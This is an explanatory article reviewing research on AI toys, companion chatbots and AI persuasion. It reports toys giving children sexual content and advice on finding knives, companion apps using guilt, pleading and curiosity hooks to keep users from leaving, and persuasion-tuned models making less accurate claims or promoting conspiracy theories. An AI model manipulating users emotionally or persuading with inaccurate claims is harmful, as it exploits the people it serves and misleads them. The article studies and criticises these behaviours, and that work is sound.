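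The interviews show that some children have this belief, but not how many, or whether chatbots caused it. Parents are also more likely to remember and repeat a striking remark than an ordinary one. A small child who talks to a grandmother on the phone has some reason to think that voices from a phone belong to people, so the child may be wrong about where a chatbot's voice comes from without confusing people with objects in general. To test Turkle's claim, researchers would need to follow children who use chatbots and similar children who don't.

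### A language model in a teddy bear

An AI toy usually contains little more than a microphone, a speaker and a wireless connection. When a child speaks, the toy sends the recording over the internet, and software turns it into text. The toy company adds instructions that the child never hears, such as a character to play and subjects to avoid. Much as with Neuro-sama, a language model then writes a reply and a synthetic voice speaks it, sometimes after a filter has checked the text.

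Few toy companies train their own models. *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, an annual report from the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, states that talking toys for children aged 3 to 12 largely use the same technology as chatbots for adults (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). A later PIRG report, described in Futurism's *Model Behavior*, suggests that leading AI companies do little to police how paying developers use their models. Whether a toy is suitable for a child therefore depends mostly on its hidden instructions and filters.

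Toys also differ in when they listen. Of the four that Murray and colleagues tested, one recorded only while someone held down a button. Another started recording when it heard its name and continued for ten seconds after the person stopped speaking. A third listened all the time and surprised the researchers by joining a nearby conversation.

### What the testers heard

PIRG first tested AI toys in 2025 and ran wider tests on seven for its 2026 report. The table shows how three of them changed, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) and Giella's *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (2026).

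| Toy | Tests in 2025 | Tests in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kumma, a teddy bear | Long sexual conversations; advice on finding knives and matches | Cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones |
| Alilo's plastic bunny | Sexually explicit answers | Explicit answers again, and advice on finding knives, bleach and plastic bags |
| Miko 3, a small robot | Protested when testers ended a conversation | Protested less often; parents can switch the chatbot off |

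FoloToy's AI bear, Kumma, improved after a scandal. The company stopped selling its AI toys for a time and, according to The National (2025), changed the bear after an internal safety audit. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reported that OpenAI said it had suspended FoloToy for violating OpenAI's policies. Alilo promised a rigorous review in December 2025, but its bunny failed again.

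The bunny and a stuffed panda from GoLabs became less reliable as conversations went on. One likely reason is that the company's instructions make up a shrinking share of the text the model works from. A short test before a toy goes on sale could easily miss this, because children may talk to a toy for much longer.

The testers were adults who deliberately asked about sex and knives. NBC News also had to coax a plush cat into describing historical atrocities, though Tangermann (2026), in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*, says this was easy. These tests show what a toy can say, but they don't measure how often a child will hear it. A three-year-old is unlikely to ask about bondage but might well ask where to find matches.

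Some faults appeared without anyone trying to provoke them. A robotic pet from Ropet unexpectedly took photographs of a researcher, even in a mode meant to prevent this. In a BBC test, a plush toy for three-year-olds answered a question about sex with advice for someone at risk of self-harm. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that nobody could find out who makes the toy, so it is unclear who could correct it.

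By early December 2026, Amazon had removed most AI toys for children from its site and said that brands must get approval before selling them. Miko's toys were among those removed, despite the improvements to the Miko 3. California and New York have also passed temporary bans on selling some of these toys.

### Do the toys hold children?

When testers said they had to go, two of the four toys in the first PIRG report sometimes discouraged them from leaving. A robot's plea got some adults to leave it switched on, so a toy's protest could plausibly get a child to play for longer. But PIRG's testers were adults, and they didn't measure whether the protests kept anyone talking.

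Real children may respond quite differently. Schlosser (2026), in *Kids go from curious to frustrated playing with AI-stuffed toys*, describes a University of Washington study in which children quickly went from curious to frustrated to openly hostile. This may be partly because speech software often misunderstands young children. If so, better software could make the toys more absorbing, and children's reactions today would be a poor guide to how children will respond in a few years.

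In a poll by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, 79% of parents were concerned about difficulties in limiting their child's use of AI toys. More than half did not want such a toy to act as a friend or give emotional comfort, but nearly one in five did. The organisation advises against AI toys for children under five and recommends "extreme caution" for those aged 6 to 13, according to Klein (2026), in *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*. The poll did not measure how long children play with the toys.

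### Learning from a robot

The best argument for talking machines is that they can teach. *Social robots* (de Winter, Dodou and colleagues, 2026) combines 78 studies that compared people who learned with a physical robot to people who learned another way or not at all. Many of the learners were schoolchildren, and some were adults.

| Comparison | Average effect on test scores (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Robot compared with no training | 0.75 |
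| Robot compared with a human teacher, all studies | 0.31 |
| Robot working alongside a teacher | 0.88 |
| Robot replacing the teacher | −0.06 |

With a *d* of 0.75, the average person taught by a robot would do better than about 77% of those who had no training. This shows that people can learn from a robot, as they can from a book. The last row is more impressive because it suggests that robots taught about as well as the teachers they replaced, at least for the narrow skills in these studies. But the results varied widely, so some robots may have taught much better than a person and others much worse, even though the average was close to zero.

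The 0.88 is probably too high an estimate for ordinary classrooms. A robot alongside a teacher is an extra resource, and any new gadget might make pupils pay more attention for a while. De Winter and colleagues note that this novelty typically fades quickly. They also included studies that did not assign people at random and gave small studies the same weight as large ones.

Comparing a robot with a tablet is a better test of whether the robot's body and social behaviour help. In 2019 Paul Vogt and colleagues gave 194 young children in the Netherlands seven English vocabulary lessons. Those who learned from a Nao robot and a tablet remembered about as many words as those who used the tablet alone, and the robot's gestures made no difference. Other studies have found an advantage for robots, so the question is still open.

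A toy or robot's conversation may matter more than its body. In an experiment reported by Ying Xu and colleagues in 2022, 117 children aged three to six listened to a story read by either a person or a voice assistant. In some groups, the reader also stopped to ask questions and respond to the answers. The questions improved children's understanding of the story about as much when the assistant asked them as when a person did. This assistant kept to one story and asked questions planned in advance, whereas an AI toy will talk about almost anything.

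In a 2015 study by James Kennedy and colleagues, which de Winter and colleagues cite, children learned less from a very sociable robot than from one without the social behaviour, perhaps because its friendliness distracted them from the lesson.

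## Companion chatbots, their goodbyes and their changed personalities

Millions of adults have installed a chatbot to act as a friend, though many parents don't want an AI toy to do the same for their child. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and the characters on Character.AI, play a friend, partner or confidant. Some people also use general assistants such as ChatGPT this way.

Using a chatbot for company is far more common than becoming attached to one. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) reports a survey in the United States and Britain by the researcher Walter Pasquarelli. Nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had used chatbots for companionship. Fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with one, and no other age group had a higher rate.

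### How the bond forms

Because a language model doesn't remember past conversations by itself, companion apps save facts and earlier messages and add some of them to the model's input. The chatbot can then ask how a user's job interview went. Replika users also choose their chatbot's name and appearance, and whether it is a friend or a romantic partner.

Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *She's Like a Person but Better*, surveyed 204 people who used Replika or ChatGPT for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30. Users liked that the chatbot responded to their feelings and tailored its replies to them, as a good friend might. They also liked that, unlike any friend, it was always available and endlessly patient. Some were deeply attached to a chatbot but denied that it was sentient, so their affection, like that of Neuro-sama's fans, did not depend on believing that the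 program had a mind.

Confiding in a chatbot seems to deepen the bond with it. For *Beyond Human Bonds*, Nikolajczyk, Maier and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 Replika users, whose relationships with the chatbot had developed in stages, much like human ones, as they disclosed more about themselves. The users valued support without judgement and did not expect to give anything in return. They noticed when the chatbot forgot things, but this did little to hold the relationship back, so accurate memory may matter less than feeling heard.

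People who already have a bond can't easily tell which feature caused it. In experiments described in PsyPost's *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, a chatbot asked either small-talk questions or deep personal ones and replied in either a warm, personal style or an impersonal one. People readily opened up when asked the deeper questions, and doing so made the chatbot seem more responsive to their needs, but its tone was the main influence.

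Constant agreement may well make people fonder of a chatbot, but the evidence for this is thinner. Developers adjust language models partly according to people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them or flatter them. A model trained this way can learn to agree too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. Many users complained when ChatGPT became less flattering in 2025, but it became less warm at the same time, so they may have missed the warmth rather than the flattery.

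### Does a label prevent closeness?

In *10 Questions to Fall in Love with A Chatbot* (2026), Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues tested whether people need to believe a partner is human to feel close to them. They had 307 people read ten answers from a possible partner's dating profile. A language model had written all the answers, but the researchers labelled the partner as either a human or an AI. The label made no significant difference to how close people felt or how interested they were. Their reactions depended more on how good and humanlike the answers seemed.

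A second experiment found that people did feel less close to a partner they thought was an AI. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 students exchange answers to a series of questions with an unseen partner for about 15 minutes. The partner's answers came either from real students or from a language model playing invented ones. When participants thought their partner was a person, the model's answers to emotional questions produced more closeness than the real students' answers did, apparently because they contained more self-disclosure. Participants who thought their partner was an AI also wrote shorter answers, but they still developed some closeness.

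The difference between the two tasks may explain the different results. Reading a profile takes little effort, while Kleinert's participants had to write about themselves, which the AI label seems to have made them less willing to do. The first experiment could also have missed a small effect.

In both experiments, the partner's answers were fixed in advance, so some closeness can evidently arise without responsiveness. A real companion chatbot, which does respond, might produce more. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show whether a label still matters after months of conversation.

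### Six ways to answer a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of closing the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations across three collections of chats, and in more than half of the longest conversations. From a farewell, the software can detect that the user is about to leave while there is still time to reply.

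To see how companion apps use that opportunity, the researchers had each of six apps reply to 200 farewells. A language model played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now", though the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies. The widely quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish and would fall to 31% with it included.

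De Freitas and colleagues conclude that some platforms actively exploit goodbyes. The audit shows that clingy replies are common, but not that anyone planned them, and the researchers say it is unclear how the behaviour arises. Character.ai advertises millions of characters written by its users, so a possessive boyfriend character may cling because a user wrote him that way. A model that has learned from a lot of fiction could also produce clingy farewells without being instructed to. Flourish shows that a companion app can work without such replies.

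They then tested the effect of such replies in an experiment with 1,161 people. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie, and the software then told them to send a goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, chosen at random, and participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. The table combines these results with those of the audit. The audit shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics.

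| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a calm day | Not manipulative | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
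| Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Carries on as if there had been no goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the friendly one, and the differences were statistically significant. Random assignment makes this good evidence that the replies caused the delay. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, sounds large because people who got the friendly goodbye sent almost nothing. The most effective reply gained about three messages and 82 seconds, which might still be valuable to a company with millions of users.

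The comparison also favours the manipulative replies, because "Goodbye and take care" closes a conversation while a hint at one more thing invites an answer. A harmless question, such as whether the user would be back tomorrow, would have made a fairer comparison. And because participants were told to say goodbye, they may have been easier to delay than people with a real reason to leave.

### Staying without enjoying it

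The hint works mainly through curiosity. It makes people think they are missing something that they can only find out by replying. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while average enjoyment stayed at about 57. Unlike a slot machine's random payouts, the hint refers to one particular thing, so it should have less effect once the user has heard what that is.

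The hint also worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. It apparently needs no bond at all.

Annoyance prolongs a chat differently, because people who object when a chatbot describes grabbing them by the arm have to type their objection, and the app counts it as another message. One participant asked, "Are you threatening me?" In the first experiment, De Freitas and colleagues linked anger to more messages and more words, but not to more time, which is consistent with people sending a few quick retorts. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of replies, since the researchers didn't assign people to be angry, and participants rated their feelings only after the chat ended.

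Many people also stayed to be polite. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant answered at least one manipulative reply. About 75% of them repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered courteously. After Jessie wrote about grabbing one person by the arm, that person offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST". In 2022, Heyselaar found no sign that people were polite to a desktop computer, but that computer had shown no messages about needing anyone.

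Guilt did not explain why people stayed, perhaps because they had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. Guilt may matter more to someone who has confided in the same companion for a year.

Some of the tactics could drive users away. Another 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional companion app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after the chatbot grabbed the user's arm, 70 after it pleaded and 60 after it complained about not getting an answer. It was 43 after the hint, not significantly different from the neutral goodbye, although people found the hint more manipulative.

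The reply that kept people longest therefore also provoked the least resistance, so companies have a reason to prefer it. But these participants were judging an app they had never used, and a user who loves a companion might be touched when it says it needs them.

### When the personality changes

A company can change a companion's personality overnight for everyone who uses it. In February 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, removed the chatbot's erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. The change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, and some took it as rejection by a partner.

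OpenAI caused a similar reaction in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many users found colder. "I lost my only friend overnight," wrote one Reddit user quoted by the Australian broadcaster SBS. After the complaints, OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o and tried to make GPT-5 warmer. In February 2026, Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* described users mourning GPT-4o, even though OpenAI said it had built the older model's warmth into newer ones.

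In a *Nature Human Behaviour* study, De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after the 2023 and 2025 updates. The figures below come from *Chatbot attachment issues*, a Harvard article by Boles (2026).

| | Replika forum | ChatGPT forum |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

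Sadness and anger about loss also became more common. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". An update can change how a companion responds but keep its name and history, so users may feel that a stranger has taken over a familiar account.

The timing makes it very likely that the updates caused the rise in negative posts. But the percentages are based on posts rather than people, and one upset user can write many posts while contented users write none. A negative post may also be an ordinary complaint about losing a paid feature. The mental health figures cover only posts that already expressed loss, and they are based on words such as "depressed" rather than on diagnoses.

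The bigger change on the Replika forum fits the app's focus on intimate relationships. It may also have been bigger because Replika's users lost a feature abruptly, while OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance.

De Freitas says attachment to an AI can give people a sense of security, and he doesn't regard it as a problem in itself. But he worries that it leaves them exposed to the company's decisions. He suspects that the strongest reactions come from a combination of users' circumstances, such as having few friends offline, and the apps' design.

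Some users try to get the old personality back. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on interviews, a survey and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, describes people writing instructions for how their companion should behave so that its personality survives an update. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reports that others export their conversations and try to rebuild the companion on another service. A few avoid chatbots altogether.

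Alcívar Ponce and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of companions that had changed or disappeared. Users described distress at the separation, symptoms of depression, and grief that they often expressed in the language of death. The review selected studies of such losses, so it is a good guide to what the grief is like but not to how many users feel it.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that people's reactions to losing a companion chatbot depend on how final the loss seems, how humanlike they consider the chatbot and whom they hold responsible. The researchers expect companies to discontinue more companions as new rules protect vulnerable users, and say that no platform has yet designed a proper ending.

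### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Studies of grief begin with people who already have a bond with a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead asked 981 ordinary adults to talk to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

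The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot: text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. They also assigned each person one of three types of conversation, which made nine conditions in all. Some people could discuss anything, some got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and others got an impersonal one, such as how history had shaped technology.

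The clearest result concerns time.

| Assigned condition | Average minutes per day |
|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 |
| Any topic | 6.02 |
| Personal topics | 5.12 |
| Impersonal topics | 4.92 |

Giving the chatbot a voice made people talk for longer, and so did letting them choose the topic. Most still did little more than the task required. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, so we can't learn much from the trial about people who spend hours a day with a companion.

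After four weeks, participants were slightly less lonely on average, but they socialised slightly less with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the study can't establish whether ChatGPT caused either change. The researchers suggest that holidays or the season might be responsible.

The next table shows how loneliness and emotional dependence differed at the end. The dependence scale measured how much people felt they needed the chatbot and how distressed they were without it. The figures are regression coefficients, which estimate differences in final scores after adjusting for starting scores, age, gender and time spent. A positive number means more loneliness or dependence.

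| Comparison | Who decided | Loneliness | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | Researchers | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | Researchers | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Personal topics instead of any topic | Researchers | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| More time per day | Participants | +0.03 | +0.10 |

All four differences in each column are statistically significant, but the ones between assigned conditions are very small, given that loneliness was scored from 1 to 4 and dependence from 1 to 5. The apparent advantages of voice also faded among people who used the chatbot more.

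Adjusting for time spent makes the comparison of voice and text less reliable than random assignment suggests, because it compares different kinds of people. Someone who spent six minutes a day with the engaging voice was typical of that group, while someone who spent six minutes typing was unusually keen.

Participants chose how long to talk, so the last row of the table doesn't prove that heavy chatbot use makes people lonely, although it is the row people quote most, usually as proof of this. A person whose relationship broke down in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. Adjusting for loneliness at the start can't rule this out. To test the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to assign some people to an hour a day and others to five minutes.

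Evidence from Replika has the same problem. *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology, describes a study in which Replika users' Reddit posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups. But in interviews, users often said they had turned to a companion when they were lonely, grieving or in a failing relationship.

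The trial's companion paper shows how misleading data on self-chosen use can be. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to look for emotional cues in nearly 400,000 ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Most cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, where researchers assigned people to voice or text, text conversations had more emotional content. This discrepancy may partly reflect small differences in how the two analyses counted cues, but people who want an emotional conversation probably also tend to choose voice.

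Phang and colleagues also found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. Among 4,076 users who answered a survey, only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend, even among those chosen because they used its voice mode very heavily. An average over all users could therefore hide serious effects on a few.

### Attachment, addiction or neither?

Psychologists disagree about what to call the bond. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of social robots and chatbots by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues. The review found that people form meaningful connections with these machines, but that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

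The reviewers used a strict definition of attachment from research on close relationships. A person must want to stay near the other, turn to them for comfort when distressed, draw on them for the confidence to explore the world, and feel distress when separated. Liking a chatbot or using it daily does not meet this definition. For addiction, they looked for loss of control, neglect of other parts of life, or continued use despite real harm.

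The review is useful because researchers often apply these words to people who simply find a chatbot comforting. However, the reviewers had lost the records of their original search, and they describe the set of 12 as non-exhaustive. They covered work up to 2025, so they did not include the study of grief on Reddit published in 2026.

That study strengthens the case for one part of the definition, distress at separation, but adds less on the other three. Posts written after a loss can suggest that the chatbot had comforted the user, but they don't show whether it gave the user confidence to do things elsewhere. People also grieve for a demolished childhood home or a cancelled television series, and few psychologists would call those bonds attachment in the strict sense.

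Some users are clearly attached to their chatbots, if attachment only means a bond that makes people seek the chatbot out and suffer when they lose it. The review gives a reason not to assume that this bond works like one between a child and a parent, or between partners, but no reason to doubt that the users' distress is real.

The case for addiction is weaker. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* notes that reactions to Replika's 2023 change resembled withdrawal, but does not treat them as a diagnosable condition. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose applying the behavioural addiction framework to chatbots, partly because of clinical reports that intensive use may have destabilised vulnerable people. Their article is a viewpoint, and they describe the clinical observations as still emerging.

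Grief alone can't settle this dispute, because people can badly miss a friend without being addicted to them. Evidence about whether users can control their use would be more relevant. Semafor interviewed a 45-year-old single mother who considers herself married to her ChatGPT companion and was working with a therapist to cut her time with it from 15 hours a day to eight. This sounds much more like a loss of control than a sad post does, but it is only one case.

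The design of companion chatbots could also make it harder for people to control their use. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* points to companions that seem to need a daily visit and apps that unlock new abilities for people who talk more often. It also cites a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. The participants came from companion chatbot groups on social media, where devoted users are probably overrepresented.

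A planned update would offer a better test. A company could change a companion's personality for a random half of its users, and for the rest a month later. Researchers could survey both groups before the first change and again during that month. They could measure distress in people who never post on Reddit, and see whether those who lost the old personality turned to friends, another chatbot or nobody.

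## Chatbots that change minds, and whether it matters that they are machines

Someone can grow fond of a companion chatbot without adopting its opinions. In experiments that measure opinions directly, a conversation about politics with a language model usually shifts them more than political advertising does. It is less clear whether it matters that the persuader is a machine, because experiments that changed only whether the persuader was labeled a machine have produced three different answers.

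### What made 19 models more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports what is probably the largest study of this kind, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each person rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated the statement again. There were more than 91,000 persuasive conversations, and the statements covered 707 issues. People could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes.

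Leading models of the time shifted people's views by about 10.6 percentage points compared with a control group. The table shows how much difference various changes made.

| Change | Extra effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of the same size | 3.5 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message by it | 2.9 |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 draft replies, open models | 2.3 |
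| The same, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to give facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

These comparisons started from different baselines, so adding up the rows would not give the effect of doing everything at once.

The two versions of GPT-4o differed only in post-training, the adjustments a developer makes after a model's main training on text. That difference affected persuasion more than a tenfold increase in computing power would. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far each draft reply would shift the user's opinion, and used its predictions to choose among the drafts. Training a model to imitate 9,000 successful conversations did not make it significantly more persuasive.

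Personalisation had little effect here, though many people worry about arguments aimed at an individual's personality or politics. In some conversations, the model was given the user's starting opinion and their reasons for it. Other models were also trained on details such as age, gender and party. No method added more than one point. Tailoring may still be useful, because a model with no information about a user can answer the objections they type. Such answers may partly explain why conversations worked better than written messages, but the conversations usually also contained much more text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of responsiveness.

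The researchers also compared eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the user's moral values. An instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, beating a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible by 2.3 points. The next best strategy beat the plain instruction by 1.4 points.

Language models and professional fact-checkers assessed 466,769 claims from the conversations. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This may be because a model told to produce many facts for one side runs out of accurate ones, so the finding doesn't show that false claims persuade better than true ones.

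### Debaters, canvassers and a pound for charity

In June 2026, researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported a harder test for AI than beating a short written message. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 6,923 people hold 18,978 typed conversations with either an AI or a human, without telling them which. In the first three of four experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on British policy.

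The researchers tried to give the human persuaders a good chance. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. The selected members of the public were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. In all three groups, the best persuaders could win up to £1,000.

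| Human persuaders | Their effect, in percentage points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 selected members of the public | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI's average effect was therefore about 13 points. Across the experiments with debaters and members of the public, no individual's estimated effect was higher than the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

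The contest took place in text, the medium that suits language models best. Canvassers can usually use their voices and faces, but these had to type. The researchers also blocked everyone from pasting, to keep out AI-written text, and the human persuaders could not start a reply while the other person was still writing. A debater in a hall, a fundraiser on a doorstep or a friend might do better.

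In the fourth experiment, the persuader asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassing firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated conversation, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The headline result, that AI was more than three times as effective, is less certain than the 14.7 pence gap (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1), because the interval for the canvassers' effect is wide relative to its size (1.5 to 11.6 pence).

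This experiment is valuable because it measured an action rather than an opinion, but the stakes were tiny. People were giving away money they had just earned from the study. The researchers offered them another pound about four and a half months later and found no lasting effect of either the AI or the canvassers.

Changes in opinion lasted a little better, and a single conversation can still have a small effect months later. In September 2026 the researchers contacted people again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

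### An AI held to human speed

Forty-three of the debaters returned for another round after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. After coaching, the debaters wrote slightly longer messages with more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant, and they remained 4.1 points behind the AI.

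The researchers also made the AI slower and its replies shorter. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The constrained version had to wait about 92 seconds and write replies of about the debaters' length. Language models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers set a new target each day to bring the overall average close to the debaters'. For example, if a model had averaged 61 words by the halfway point, its target for the second half would be 41, for an overall average of 51.

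| Persuader | Words per message | Delay in seconds | Distance behind the unrestricted AI, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |

The constrained AI and the coached debaters tied almost exactly, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 points either way.

The constrained AI had the same knowledge as before and could still write clear, grammatical, even-tempered prose. If polished sentences explained the AI's lead, much of that lead should have survived. Processing fluency is a poor explanation too, because a longer message is unlikely to be easier to take in than a short one, though nobody measured it. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 used more long words than human persuaders did, and suggests that this may have made it seem authoritative. That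 might help an AI, but style was apparently not enough to put it ahead in the contest with debaters.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the constrained AI was less persuasive because it gave people less information. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted AI. People rated the constrained AI about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale for its arguments and for how much they had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower for enjoyment and feeling understood. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

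The last figure needs some caution because it compares averages for 13 groups that differed in many other ways. The constrained AI also replied more slowly, wrote shorter replies and made fewer claims, so the experiment can't show which of these changes mattered most. Long, instant replies may leave people little time to think of objections, as fast music might. The constrained AI tied with the debaters but seems to have written more. Its conversations averaged 6.4 exchanges and theirs 4.7, so by a rough calculation the AI wrote about 350 words in total and the debaters about 280.

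Another experiment seems to contradict the emphasis on quantity. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot argued with people against conspiracy theories they believed. Telling it to be concise halved the length of its replies and removed about a third of its claims, without making it detectably less persuasive. The only instruction that clearly made it less persuasive was to argue without evidence.

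The two results conflict less than they seem to. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect follows the logarithm of the number of claims, so each extra claim adds less than the one before. On that pattern, cutting the claims from 37 to 12 lowers the effect by about 4 points, but cutting them by a third lowers it by only about 1.5. *Just the Facts* would probably have missed a drop that small, since its margins of error on similar comparisons were more than 4 points.

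It is also unclear how people process so many claims. They may weigh each one, which would be the central route to persuasion. They may be waiting for the one argument that suits them, or they may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, which would be the peripheral route. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish these explanations. They point out that opinions formed with little thought usually fade faster, and that the AI's effect did not fade faster than the human one. But the later estimate of the human effect was too imprecise for this to be a strong test.

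### People rarely spot the false claims

If people respond mainly to the number of claims, whether those claims are true may matter little to how well they persuade. In the contest with debaters, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People also seemed almost unable to tell when a persuader was making things up. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had lied.

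In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, and people found the chatbot more informative and collaborative when it argued for the theory.

In the same experiments, however, telling a model to provide only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and later corrections reversed the damage. Large changes of belief were also more common when the chatbot argued against the theory. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on whoever trains and instructs the model. The contest with debaters is further evidence of this, because some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate.

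### AI or human: three experiments, three answers

The researchers in the debaters study did not ask people whether they thought their partner was an AI, but getting 294 words in under a second was a fairly obvious clue. When the AI was constrained to write more slowly and briefly, people rated it 7.5 points more humanlike, but it persuaded them less. Seeming more human evidently did not make up for the lost information. To learn whether seeming human matters at all, researchers have to keep the messages the same and change only what people believe about the sender.

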